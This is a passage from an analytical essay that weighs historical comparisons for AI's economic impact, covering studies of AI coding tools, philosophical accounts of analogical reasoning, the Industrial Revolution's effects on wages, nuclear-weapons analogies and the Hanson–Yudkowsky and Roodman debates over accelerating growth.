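
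The speed of adoption so far is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. GitHub released the first widely used AI coding assistant in June 2022. By the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were writing about a third of new software functions with help from AI, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Electric motors took about 25 years to go from 0.5% to a similar share of factory power. The comparison is loose, since a programmer can try an assistant in an afternoon and a motor needs wiring. The productivity gains went to experienced programmers, although beginners used AI more. Early adoption of AI may therefore resemble the mill in Taftville, where a new motor turned the old shafts.

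### Much more code, somewhat more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far gains in coding reach the finished product. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

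| Tools adopted | Increase in commits (saved sets of code changes) |
| --- | --- |
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | 40% |
| Also agents that write code alongside the developer | 140% |
| Also agents that work alone on a task | 180% |

With all three kinds of tool, the number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, but the number of releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value so far below 1 means extra code is a poor replacement for review.

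A simplified version of their model has one stage of coding and one of review, with equal weights:

output = (0.5 × code^−3 + 0.5 × review^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Code and review both start at 1, which makes output 1 as well. If code rises to 2.8 and review stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code could not raise it above 1.26. If review also rises to 2.8, output rises to 2.8 too.

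So the same model that explains the small effect also allows for a sudden large one if AI becomes able to do the reviewing. The estimated effect has already grown as the tools improved. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, a third of the increase from all three kinds of tool together.

Effects on users are smaller still. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps overall since mid-2025, but no increase in the use of new apps during the first three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and either explanation fits the data. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, so it could miss much of the benefit.

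AI has improved faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts of what AI could do by the end of 2026 were too low.

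Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on several tests. The median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low.

These results make it more likely that AI will meet a definition based on capability early, but they are weaker evidence that it will soon meet one based on effects. In software, which Demirer and colleagues consider by far the most advanced use of generative AI, Narayanan and Kapoor have so far been right that human work in later stages limits the gains. Whether it continues to do so depends on how soon machines can take over that work, and forecasters who underestimated AI's progress may also underestimate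 how quickly that will happen.

### Signs that appear early

People can check some things while a technology is still spreading. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) sort inventions by how long they raise productivity growth. The light bulb made workers more productive as it spread, but growth returned to normal once everyone had one. The dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and led to further inventions, such as redesigned factories. The microscope made research more productive, which can raise growth for longer still.

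Baily and colleagues look for wide adoption, further inventions, continuing improvement in the core technology and signs that it helps researchers. They find substantial evidence that generative AI resembles both the dynamo, which led to further inventions, and the microscope, which helped researchers. They still consider its effect on growth uncertain, and cite a survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings.

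These signs can be checked within a few years, unlike claims about potential. If adoption stalled or the models stopped improving, people would have reason to lower their expectations. But the signs are weak evidence of how large the effects will be. Baily and colleagues' list of general purpose technologies includes some whose effects differed greatly in size, such as the domestication of plants and lean production, a way of running factories with little waste and small stocks.

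## What makes a comparison with a past technology sound?

People who expect AI to raise productivity slowly because electric motors did are reasoning by analogy. They infer that a less familiar case, the target, will share some further feature with a case they know well, the source. How alike the two cases are overall is a poor guide to how far to trust the inference.

### Why counting likenesses fails

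In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse laid out analogies as tables with one column for each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by Paul Bartha, uses her layout for an argument Thomas Reid made in 1785: Earth and Mars both orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and Earth supports life, so Mars may too. The rows show how far the planets resemble each other, while each column shows how one planet's features are connected, such as whether turning on an axis helps support life.

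The table contains known likenesses, known differences and open features, which the source has and the target may or may not have. The conclusion of the argument is one of the open features. Hesse had three requirements for an acceptable argument:

- Some of the likenesses must be observable.
- In the source, the likenesses must be causally related to the feature in the conclusion.
- Nobody must have shown that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source.

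Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid, because it flows from hot places to cold ones. That analogy failed by Hesse's standard when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, isn't conserved.

Causes matter because an extra similarity can be irrelevant to the conclusion or even count against it. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was probably a better place for life then.

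Comparisons between AI and the Industrial Revolution often only list similarities. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists ten, including lower costs, pollution and new consumer habits. Railway timetables changed how people lived, and chatbots may too, but we can't infer anything about wages from that similarity.

Bartha thinks Hesse was on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, and suggested that metal points would attract lightning too. He was right, although nobody knew of a causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction. Bartha therefore proposes two more flexible conditions. First, the shared features must be clearly connected in the source to the feature in the conclusion, which could be through a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. Second,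 there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it.

An argument that meets these conditions often shows only that an idea is worth investigating. People who compare AI with steam tend to conclude from this that the idea is probably true, which needs more evidence.

### Norton's alternative

John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that Hesse's and Bartha's schemes keep growing more elaborate and still leave the hard decisions to intuition. In his view, a particular fact that covers both cases justifies an analogy.

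His clearest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon, grow, and merge with the advancing bright part. Mountain tops on Earth catch the morning sun in the same way. But Galileo's argument depends much less on this resemblance than on the facts that the moon's dark patches are shadows and that sunlight travels in straight lines. From these facts and some geometry, he calculated that the highest mountains rose about four miles. He could have made the same argument by comparing the moon to a head turning in a lamplit room instead of to the Earth.

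Engineers also judge an analogy by testing it, rather than by weighing likenesses against differences. The Reynolds analogy, for example, lets them estimate how quickly a fluid in a pipe loses heat by measuring how much friction slows it, which is easier. Experiments show that the analogy works roughly for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids.

Bartha objects that Norton's approach works well only when people already know the fact the two cases share or can easily infer it. Often they hope to discover that fact through the analogy. The objection is fair for AI, since nobody yet knows whether it resembles steam and electricity in the respects that matter. In practice, though, both philosophers would ask an economist who compares AI with steam to say what caused the effect in Britain and then look for that cause today.

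Many comparisons don't specify what is being compared. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) point out in *AI is (not) the new* that calling AI a new printing press could be a claim about how widely knowledge spreads, who has authority over it, or how fast culture changes. They ask people to specify the activity a technology affects, the principle by which it organises that activity, and the mechanism. They also distinguish effects that follow from the mechanism itself, such as identical printed copies, from those that depend on human choices, such as the split in the Catholic Church. The first example is weaker than they suggest, because McKitterick found that early printing introduced variation between copies, and a comparison can also fail because it gets the past wrong.

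### Will the gains come slowly?

The table sets out the argument from steam in Hesse's way.

| | Steam in Britain | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likeness | Firms had to move workers into factories | Firms have to reorganise work to get the full benefit |
| Difference | Early engines burned a lot of coal, and steam power became cheaper slowly | The cost of computing falls quickly |
| Difference | The industries that used steam were a small part of the economy | AI has uses in most kinds of office work |
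| Open feature | Productivity gains were negligible until 1830, about 60 years after Watt's patent | Unknown |

Kishtainy attributes the delay to the small size of the steam-powered industries and the need to reorganise. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) notes that even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of British workers. He also attributes the delay partly to how much coal the early engines used.

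Cost and a limited range of industries that can use the technology are much smaller obstacles for AI than they were for steam. The need to reorganise work remains, as it did for the programmers Demirer and colleagues studied, whose extra code still had to wait for human review. The comparison with steam is therefore a good reason to expect some delay, though probably not one of sixty years.

Crafts did not expect AI to take that long either. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), a summary of his later work, reports his view that Western societies have become quicker at exploiting new technology. He credited better science, more spending on research and more sophisticated capital markets, which should help AI too. Kishtainy also expects AI to affect productivity sooner than the earlier technologies did, though perhaps without spectacular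 growth.

The choice of comparison matters even more if AI becomes much more capable. Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that AI is beginning to emerge as a general purpose technology. Such technologies usually bring broad economic, military and political change, but frictions make it happen gradually and in stages. But if AI eventually replaces human labour in most areas, he thinks the closest comparisons would be the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

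So the same technology could have two quite different sets of precedents, and we can't tell from history which set applies, because that depends on what the machines turn out to be able to do. Much of the delay with electric motors occurred because people had to redesign factories and learn new ways of working. If AI could do most of the redesigning, one of the main reasons for delay would disappear, though laws and construction would still take time. The argument from electricity therefore gets weaker as AI gets better at doing the work needed to adopt it.

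### Will wages stagnate first?

Comparisons with the Industrial Revolution's effect on wages usually rest on Allen's finding that British wages stagnated while output per worker rose, but economists disagree about that finding. Crafts shows that it depends partly on which prices economists use to adjust wages. Adjusting for the cost of living measures what workers could afford, while adjusting for the prices of everything Britain produced measures how much of the value of that output they received. Cotton cloth and other exports became much cheaper, so output prices rose less than the cost of living.

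| Britain | Increase, 1770–1840 |
| --- | --- |
| Output per worker | 43.9% |
| Earnings, adjusted for the prices of British output | 39.8% |
| Earnings, adjusted for the cost of living | 27.1% |

Labour's share of national income rises when earnings, measured against the prices of output, grow faster than output per worker. Between 1800 and 1840 those earnings rose by 34.2% and output per worker by 26.4%. Starting from a share of 55.8% in 1800:

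share in 1840 = 55.8% × 1.342 / 1.264 = 59.2%

Labour's share would be 51.3%, a clear fall, if the cost of living were used instead. Allen did not have the better price index when he estimated that the share fell to 49.0% in 1840 and 44.4% in 1860. By Crafts's figures, it was 60.2% in 1860. Profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but landlords lost almost as much as capitalists gained.

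Estimates of the change in living standards vary widely. Crafts cites figures ranging from 12% to 46.5% for the growth in workers' purchasing power between 1780 and 1840. Output per worker grew by 38.4% over the same period, so by the highest estimate, purchasing power did not lag behind output.

Crafts thinks wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. Despite the period's famous inventions, output per worker was only 15.9% higher in 1820 than in 1770. Meanwhile, annual population growth tripled, from about 0.36% to 1.13%. Going by earlier experience, he calculates that this population growth should have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was a good result. Rich countries today have no such population boom, and if AI raises productivity quickly, neither cause of slow wage growth will apply. The argument from Britain is therefore a weak basis for predicting average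 wages.

The comparison is much stronger for workers in a single trade. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes what happened to the handloom weavers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century, but only 300 by about 1795. Cheap yarn created more weaving work, and thousands of people, including many former spinners, took up weaving at home before power looms spread.

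| Handloom weavers | Early | Peak | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 37,000 (1780) | 240,000 (1820) | 43,000 (1850) |
| Weekly wage, in pence | 75 (1770) | 276 (1805) | 75 (1830) |

The peaks came at different times. Wages had been falling for fifteen years while the number of weavers was still high.

David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but changed his mind within two years. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him. They explain that higher productivity can fail to raise wages because employers pay for what one more worker would add, which may be much less than the average worker produces. Suppose 100 workers in a mill weave 1,000 yards a day. With new looms, 50 workers weave 2,000 yards, mostly by watching the machines. Output per worker has quadrupled, but another worker would add almost nothing,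 so the mill has no reason to raise wages to attract one.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. Programmers who review code may now be in the position weavers were in around 1790, because machines have made code easier to produce and reviewers scarcer. If machines learn to review code, the programmers' wages could fall as the weavers' did. We can't infer from the British case how long that would take.

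Politics was also part of the cause. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Workers in most rich countries now have both rights. This difference is important, but the rights may not be enough to protect wages. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative notes in its summary of the paper that automation since 1980 has lowered real wages for the workers it affected.

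### Will new work replace the old?

Kishtainy observes that two centuries of new technology have not led to ever-rising unemployment. Under Bartha's first condition, a comparison based on this record must explain what produced it. Kishtainy draws his explanation from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. New technologies created tasks that people could do better than machines, such as the work of engineers, telephone operators and software designers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

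The Industrial Revolution was slow to help workers. Acemoglu and Johnson say new tasks were not widespread until after about 1850, too late for a weaver who lost his living in 1820. Crafts sees earlier signs of them in the growth of lower-middle-class families, from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. But a larger lower middle class is not quite the same as new kinds of work, so his figures don't show when new tasks became widespread.

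Even if new tasks had appeared at once, the mechanism would have worked only if people could do them better or more cheaply than machines. A power loom could weave but could not keep accounts, repair itself or operate a telephone exchange. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) lists the automation of cognitive tasks among the features that could make AI's effects unlike those of earlier automation. If AI can learn a new task as soon as someone invents it, new work will still appear, but people may not do it. If a machine can do a new job for $2 an hour, few employers will pay a person much more for the same result.

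Kishtainy considers this possibility and is fairly relaxed about it. He cites William Nordhaus's tests of whether the economy is heading for unlimited productivity growth, and the economy was far from meeting most of them. Much of the economy is physical, and AI would have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe toddlers to take it over. This is a reasonable argument about which jobs will last longest, but it doesn't support the historical argument, because it depends on robots still being worse than people at physical work, and that could change. It also has little bearing on accountants, whose work is not physical.

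The most reassuring of the three predictions has the longest record behind it, but it also depends most heavily on people remaining better than machines at many tasks, which AI might change. The record is good evidence while that remains true. We could learn very little from it about machines that could do nearly everything more cheaply. Acemoglu and Restrepo see a danger well short of that point, because firms may choose to develop AI that replaces workers instead of AI that gives teachers and doctors more to do.

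### Nuclear weapons as a source

Nuclear weapons are the other common comparison for AI, mostly among people concerned with safety and international politics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of the bomb, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

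Critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons can point to many differences. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments controlled the early bomb, but private companies lead in AI. Inspectors can track uranium more easily than software. Hiroshima convinced nearly everyone that the bomb was dangerous, and there is no similar agreement about AI's dangers.

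Hatz accepts most of this but argues that an analogy can be useful in three ways even without close likeness. Nuclear history supplies concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into a proposal that rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter any state from seizing an AI monopoly. It also supplies warnings, and it widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss. For example, the United States proposed in the 1946 Baruch Plan that an international body control dangerous nuclear activities, so a similar proposal for AI has a serious precedent.

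Comparisons with past technologies can clearly widen the range of ideas people consider. Philosophers have long recognised that an analogy can suggest a hypothesis or support one, and it can do the first without the second. For example, the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, shows that serious people can propose such control, but because the plan failed, it isn't evidence that such control works.

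A past case must resemble the present more closely than Hatz allows if it is to serve as a warning. One of the works she reviews blames the plan's failure on Soviet fears that it would lock in an American lead, and concludes that rivals will reject AI agreements that do the same. That conclusion holds only if today's governments would react as Stalin's did. They may well, but this is still an ordinary analogy, in which the cause found in the past case must also be present in the new one. Another of Hatz's examples is the discovery that a nuclear policy would *not* work for AI. This is useful, but the knowledge comes from studying AI, and nuclear history only suggested what to check.

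Her sample also favours her conclusion. She included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, which would have excluded most people who considered the comparison and found it useless. Another problem, raised in the works themselves, is that there was only one nuclear age, so nobody can check whether the same policies would have succeeded or failed a second time.

Some of the more careful proposals borrow a single mechanism from a past technology. Nuclear inspectors monitor uranium because bombs need it and few places can enrich it. Advanced AI needs specialised chips, and few companies can make them, so governments might monitor chips instead. Sastry and colleagues develop this idea and also explain its limits. Chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and a thief can copy a trained model without the chips used to train it. A critic can dispute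 each of these points separately, which is much harder with a general claim that AI is like the bomb.

### Comforting stories

People can also choose a historical comparison to avoid an unpleasant thought. In October 2026 the historian Adam Tooze complained in *Against historic normalization* that popular analogies tend to have reassuring endings that nobody needs to spell out: fascism lost, the West won the Cold War, and the nuclear arms race stayed under control. People who use these analogies may underestimate the danger they are in, and especially how new it is.

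He mainly criticises the comparison between the AI race and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He thinks the two differ in their political economy, because private wealth, risky debt and financial engineering are paying for AI. He repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

Tooze's objection is an excellent one against the inference that a government could stop AI as easily as it could have stopped the bomb. It hardly affects other inferences, such as that spies might steal AI companies' secrets because Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. The way investors finance AI companies gives no reason to think their secrets are safer. Tooze has found a critical difference of the kind Bartha asks for, but whether it is critical depends on the conclusion being drawn.

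His complaint about comfort applies beyond his own examples, which don't include the Industrial Revolution. Makrehchi, for instance, emphasises that past disruptive changes eventually became governable. But only societies that survived can look back on their history, so the record would look much the same even if some of the dangers had been very great. Not all analogies are comforting, though. The weavers' story is grim, and people who compare AI with nuclear weapons are often trying to alarm their readers.

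The economist Paul Krugman had been more hopeful that June about learning from history. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) concedes that it is odd to look to the past for guidance on something that has never existed, but thinks history can still offer valuable insights if people study several episodes. He notes that commentators have relied heavily on electrification, which he considers a good choice because it helped economists understand why computers took so long to raise productivity. But he wants to give two other episodes equal weight. One is the long productivity boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies did not drive. The other is the boom that computers eventually brought, which faded after about ten years.

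These episodes suggest different lessons. Electrification suggests that the gains from a new technology will come after a delay, the computer boom that they may be brief, and the postwar boom that growth may have little to do with the latest invention. Someone who had looked only at electricity would probably be too confident. Looking at more episodes corrects for that, but it can't fully answer Tooze's objection, because past cases can't include something that has never happened. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued at length over whether past revolutions form a series that can be used to predict the next one.

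### The fourth industrial revolution

Some comparisons involve no inference. When Klaus Schwab popularised the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" in 2016, he argued that current changes should count as a separate revolution because of their speed, scope and effect on whole systems. Jeremy Rifkin, who had written a book about a third industrial revolution, objected that these changes were part of the digital revolution already under way.

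The economist Carlota Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, similarly places AI within the revolution in computing and communications that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s, though she expects AI to transform or eliminate many industries. She compares it with synthetic materials such as nylon and plastics, which spread through every industry in the twentieth century, made many skills obsolete and ruined several countries that exported natural materials. Even so, Perez calls these materials a revolutionary technology rather than a technological revolution.

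Kishtainy, by contrast, thinks we may well be living through a fourth industrial revolution, after those of steam, electricity and computing. Makrehchi also makes AI the fourth revolution in one of his comparisons, but his first three are the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, all within fifty years.

Kishtainy and Perez could agree about every effect AI will have and still disagree about what to call it. The label suggests that the change will be large, but it gives no cause that researchers could look for now. Crafts uses the same label but gives a reason, namely that AI could make research more productive. Whichever number they give the revolution, researchers can test that by measuring whether laboratories that use AI discover more for the same effort.

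Perez's classification could matter in a similar way if someone used it to make a prediction. Firms have spent decades buying computers, connecting them and learning to work with them. If AI mainly builds on that investment, its gains could arrive quickly. But if AI requires firms to reorganise as thoroughly as factories did for electric motors, much of that investment may not help.

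## Can past revolutions be treated as a series that predicts the next one?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the agricultural and industrial revolutions are similar enough to give a rough idea of what a third would be like. He measures how much growth sped up each time and assumes the next jump would be about as large. He doesn't ask whether the causes of an earlier episode are present again, as people do when they compare AI with electrification. His method is an outside view, a prediction from the record of similar cases, called the reference class. An inside view predicts from the causes at work in the new case.

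### Three eras of growth

Hanson explained the idea for general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He divides human history into eras of foraging, farming and industry, and thinks the economy doubled at fairly regular intervals within each. For the foraging era he measures growth by population, which rose from about 10,000 early humans to 4 million modern ones over 2 million years, or between eight and nine doublings.

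| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous era | Length of the switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | – | – |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold | A few thousand years |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold | A few centuries |

Each switch took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. A new way of producing things can grow quickly for a long time before it noticeably affects total output. Suppose a new sector makes up 1% of output and doubles every 15 years, while the rest barely grows. At first it adds only about 0.05 percentage points to yearly growth. After a century it is half the economy and adds about fifty times as much.

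If the next jump is between 60-fold and 250-fold, the new doubling time follows by division:

15 years / 60 = 0.25 years, or three months

15 years / 250 = 0.06 years, or about three weeks

Hanson gives a doubling time of a week to a month, both in the article and in his blog post *Outside View of Singularity*, which is faster than these figures imply. Even at the slow end of these figures, output would grow 16-fold in a year. If the switch were as quick as the earlier ones relative to the old doubling time, it would take less than 15 years.

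Hanson estimates the date of the next switch by counting how many times the economy doubled in each era. It doubled about nine times in the foraging era and seven times in the farming era. By 2008 it had doubled ten times in the industrial era, so by this count another switch was already overdue.

He also suggests that the cause could be machines that do most mental work, which a factory could copy in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a person. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so he thinks only something that replaces or greatly improves human labour could speed up the whole economy that much. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of manufacturing, which was under 10% of American output.

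### Two fits to the same history

The forecast of weeks or months depends on how the eras are fitted to the data. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried two methods on De Long's output series, with newer population estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE. One method simply adds together several economies, each growing at its own constant rate. The other combines an old economy and a new one like this:

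output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A higher value makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. In Hanson's best fit, a is 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with foraging for land and workers, and 0.094 for the switch to industry, which helped farming as well as replacing it.

| | Simple addition | Combined formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
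| Eras of human production | Four, with an extra one from 1730 that doubles every 58 years | Three |
| Industrial doubling time | 15 years | 6.3 years, once the switch is complete |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Growth from 1900 to 2000, predicted from data up to 1900 | 35-fold | 22-fold |
| Next doubling time | About 18 days, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

The series actually grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000, so the combined formula, which Hanson preferred, did much worse on that test. The two methods fit the whole record almost equally well, but one gives a next doubling time of about two weeks, while the other allows anything up to four years.

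Growth has been slower than Hanson's preferred fit of the combined formula implied. He estimated that the new economy would overtake the old one in 2020. At that point the growth rate would be the average of the two economies' rates, so output would double in about 12.5 years. World output actually took 19 years to double before 2019, or about 16 with De Long's allowance for new goods, which Hanson's data include.

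Hanson's confidence varied too. Hanson (1998), *Long-Run Growth Trends*, put the next doubling time between one month and four years. The May 2000 version of the paper says it is hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change will probably come within a century. By December, he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" it.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In June 2008, Yudkowsky answered Hanson's blog post with a parable, *The Outside View's Domain*. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that waking and sleep come from each other, that life and death are opposites in the same way, and that the living must therefore come from the dead. Sleep and death are alike in some ways, but they don't share the feature that makes sleepers wake up.

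Later that year Yudkowsky said he distrusted any attempt to extend a pattern across a change in the causes that produced it. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If the number doubles every 18 months, it grows about 100-fold in ten years. Human engineers produced that trend. If minds that think a million times faster replaced them, those minds would do 10 million years' worth of thinking in ten years, but anyone who just extended the graph would still expect chips to improve 100-fold. Yudkowsky thought it far more likely that progress would speed up, though he would not say by how much.

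One reader replied that computers already do a growing share of chip design, and that each generation of chips needs more of their help just to keep the old pace. This is a fair point about gradual automation, but it is much less convincing as a reason to expect a million-fold increase in thinking speed to change nothing.

In his reply, *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson argues that no feature is deep or superficial in itself, and that which features matter depends on the purpose. We need a hammer's length and the weight of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. Comparing a hammer with a mask because they are the same colour is therefore sensible if we are decorating, but silly if we want to know how hard each would be to carry. For predicting the effects of machine minds, he thinks the economics of innovation and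 growth picks out the right features, and that in those terms farming and industry are relevantly similar to what may come next. Hanson and Yudkowsky continued the argument for weeks, and their posts are now collected in a book.

Yudkowsky's rule applies somewhat differently to Hanson than to someone who extends Moore's law. The causes of growth changed with farming and again with industry, and Hanson assumes that another such change would bring a jump of similar size, not that the industrial growth rate would continue. So the rule should be applied to whatever determines the size of the jumps, which nobody knows. Hanson suggests that a new way of growing may only be possible once the economy reaches a certain size. That might explain when the switches came, but not why a jump would be 60-fold instead of threefold. Without such an explanation, the forecast of weeks or months has little support.

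The farming and industrial revolutions do support a more modest claim, that long-run growth can become many times faster. That is true whatever caused them and however much a steam engine differs from a machine mind. Yudkowsky's approach has its own weakness, because a prediction that progress will speed up by an unstated amount at an unstated time is very hard to prove wrong.

### Which inventions belong in the series?

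Hanson leaves out fire, writing, computers and plastics because he thinks none of them changed the basic growth rate of its era. Printing would be left out for the same reason, since economists have found no sign of its effect in data on income per person. Hanson treats science as a possible cause of the industrial era rather than a separate revolution. From around 1750, the number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years, while world output at that time took about a century to double. This is the pattern expected of a fast-growing sector in a slow-growing economy, although Hanson considers the evidence weak.

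Hanson chose cases in which growth had jumped, so they can reasonably be used to estimate how large a jump is when one happens, but not how often a great invention produces one. Of five great changes (farming, writing, printing, industry and computers), only farming and industry changed the growth rate for good, so the typical result is no jump. Being certain that AI belongs on such a list would therefore be no reason to expect output to double every few months.

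Including smaller jumps also changes the forecast. Hanson's simple addition splits the industrial switch in two, with a 15-fold jump around 1730 and a fourfold jump around 1903. These jumps produce the forecasts of one year and four years. He found the extra era hard to interpret and suspected that it appeared only because simple addition can't represent a slow switch. He may be right, but choosing whether to split the switch changes the forecast by a factor of up to a hundred.

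Two jumps give little basis for predicting a third. If each is a random draw from the same bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard formula for predicting the next draw gives an 80% range for the speedup of about 3-fold to 5,500-fold, or a doubling time between one day and five and a half years. The 95% range includes growth becoming tens of thousands of times slower. Hanson's combined formula gives a more precise forecast partly because it includes another jump, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human population, though he concedes that brain size isn't directly comparable with output.

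A commenter on *The Outside View's Domain* compared predicting the next revolution from past ones to predicting the next Miss World's shoe size because the last four winners had progressively smaller feet. The comparison is a little unfair, since economists have some reason to think that larger economies produce more innovations. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz similarly doubts that two transitions justify talk of "phases" that follow a simple formula. Ege Erdil replied that we can't assume the present growth rate will last forever either. Both are right, so a forecaster who rejects Hanson's series still needs another basis for expecting steady growth.

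### Roodman's single curve

The revolutions may not have been separate jumps at all. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky observes that the same history could reflect either new ways of growing or continuous acceleration. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, developed the second possibility for Open Philanthropy. In simplified form, his equation is:

growth rate = s × output^B

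Here s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, perhaps because more people have more ideas, and one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Roodman estimates that B has been about 0.55 since 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 63 years.

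Roodman added random shocks, to represent events such as plagues and wars, and ran the model thousands of times. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might explode or collapse, rather than as something that will literally happen. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gives 2047, and contrasts it with a reasonable inside view in which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less.

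On a suitably scaled graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like what he calls "gentle ripples" around a straight line, but his own test shows that the industrial one was a larger departure. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high, even when he included the earlier data in the fit. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that the last half-century fell far behind the long-run trend.

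A smooth curve with Roodman's exponent would reach infinity in 2047 only if output doubled between 2019 and about 2028. That requires growth of roughly 8% a year, more than twice the average from 2000 to 2019.

An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

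Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that acceleration depended on a loop. More output allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output. The loop broke once richer families began having fewer children, so Davidson isn't surprised that growth has not accelerated since about 1880. Yudkowsky warned against extending the curve beyond that date in this way, because one of its causes had gone.

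Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the loop could return if machines can do people's work. More output would then fund more machine workers, which would take the place of the children people are no longer having. This is a better argument than the curve because it specifies what would have to be true for growth to accelerate again.

Korotayev draws the opposite conclusion from a similar curve. He finds that a simple formula describes the growth of complexity on Earth over billions of years very closely, but he thinks the date when the formula reaches infinity more probably marks the start of a long slowdown. We can't use the fit to choose between his view and Roodman's, because they mainly disagree about what happens after the data end.

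### How much can the early data show?

Ben Garfinkel doubts that anyone can tell whether economic growth rose along a smooth curve or in a few jumps. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he examined the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that growth has risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel concluded that growth clearly accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off change explains this at least as well as a long-standing trend.

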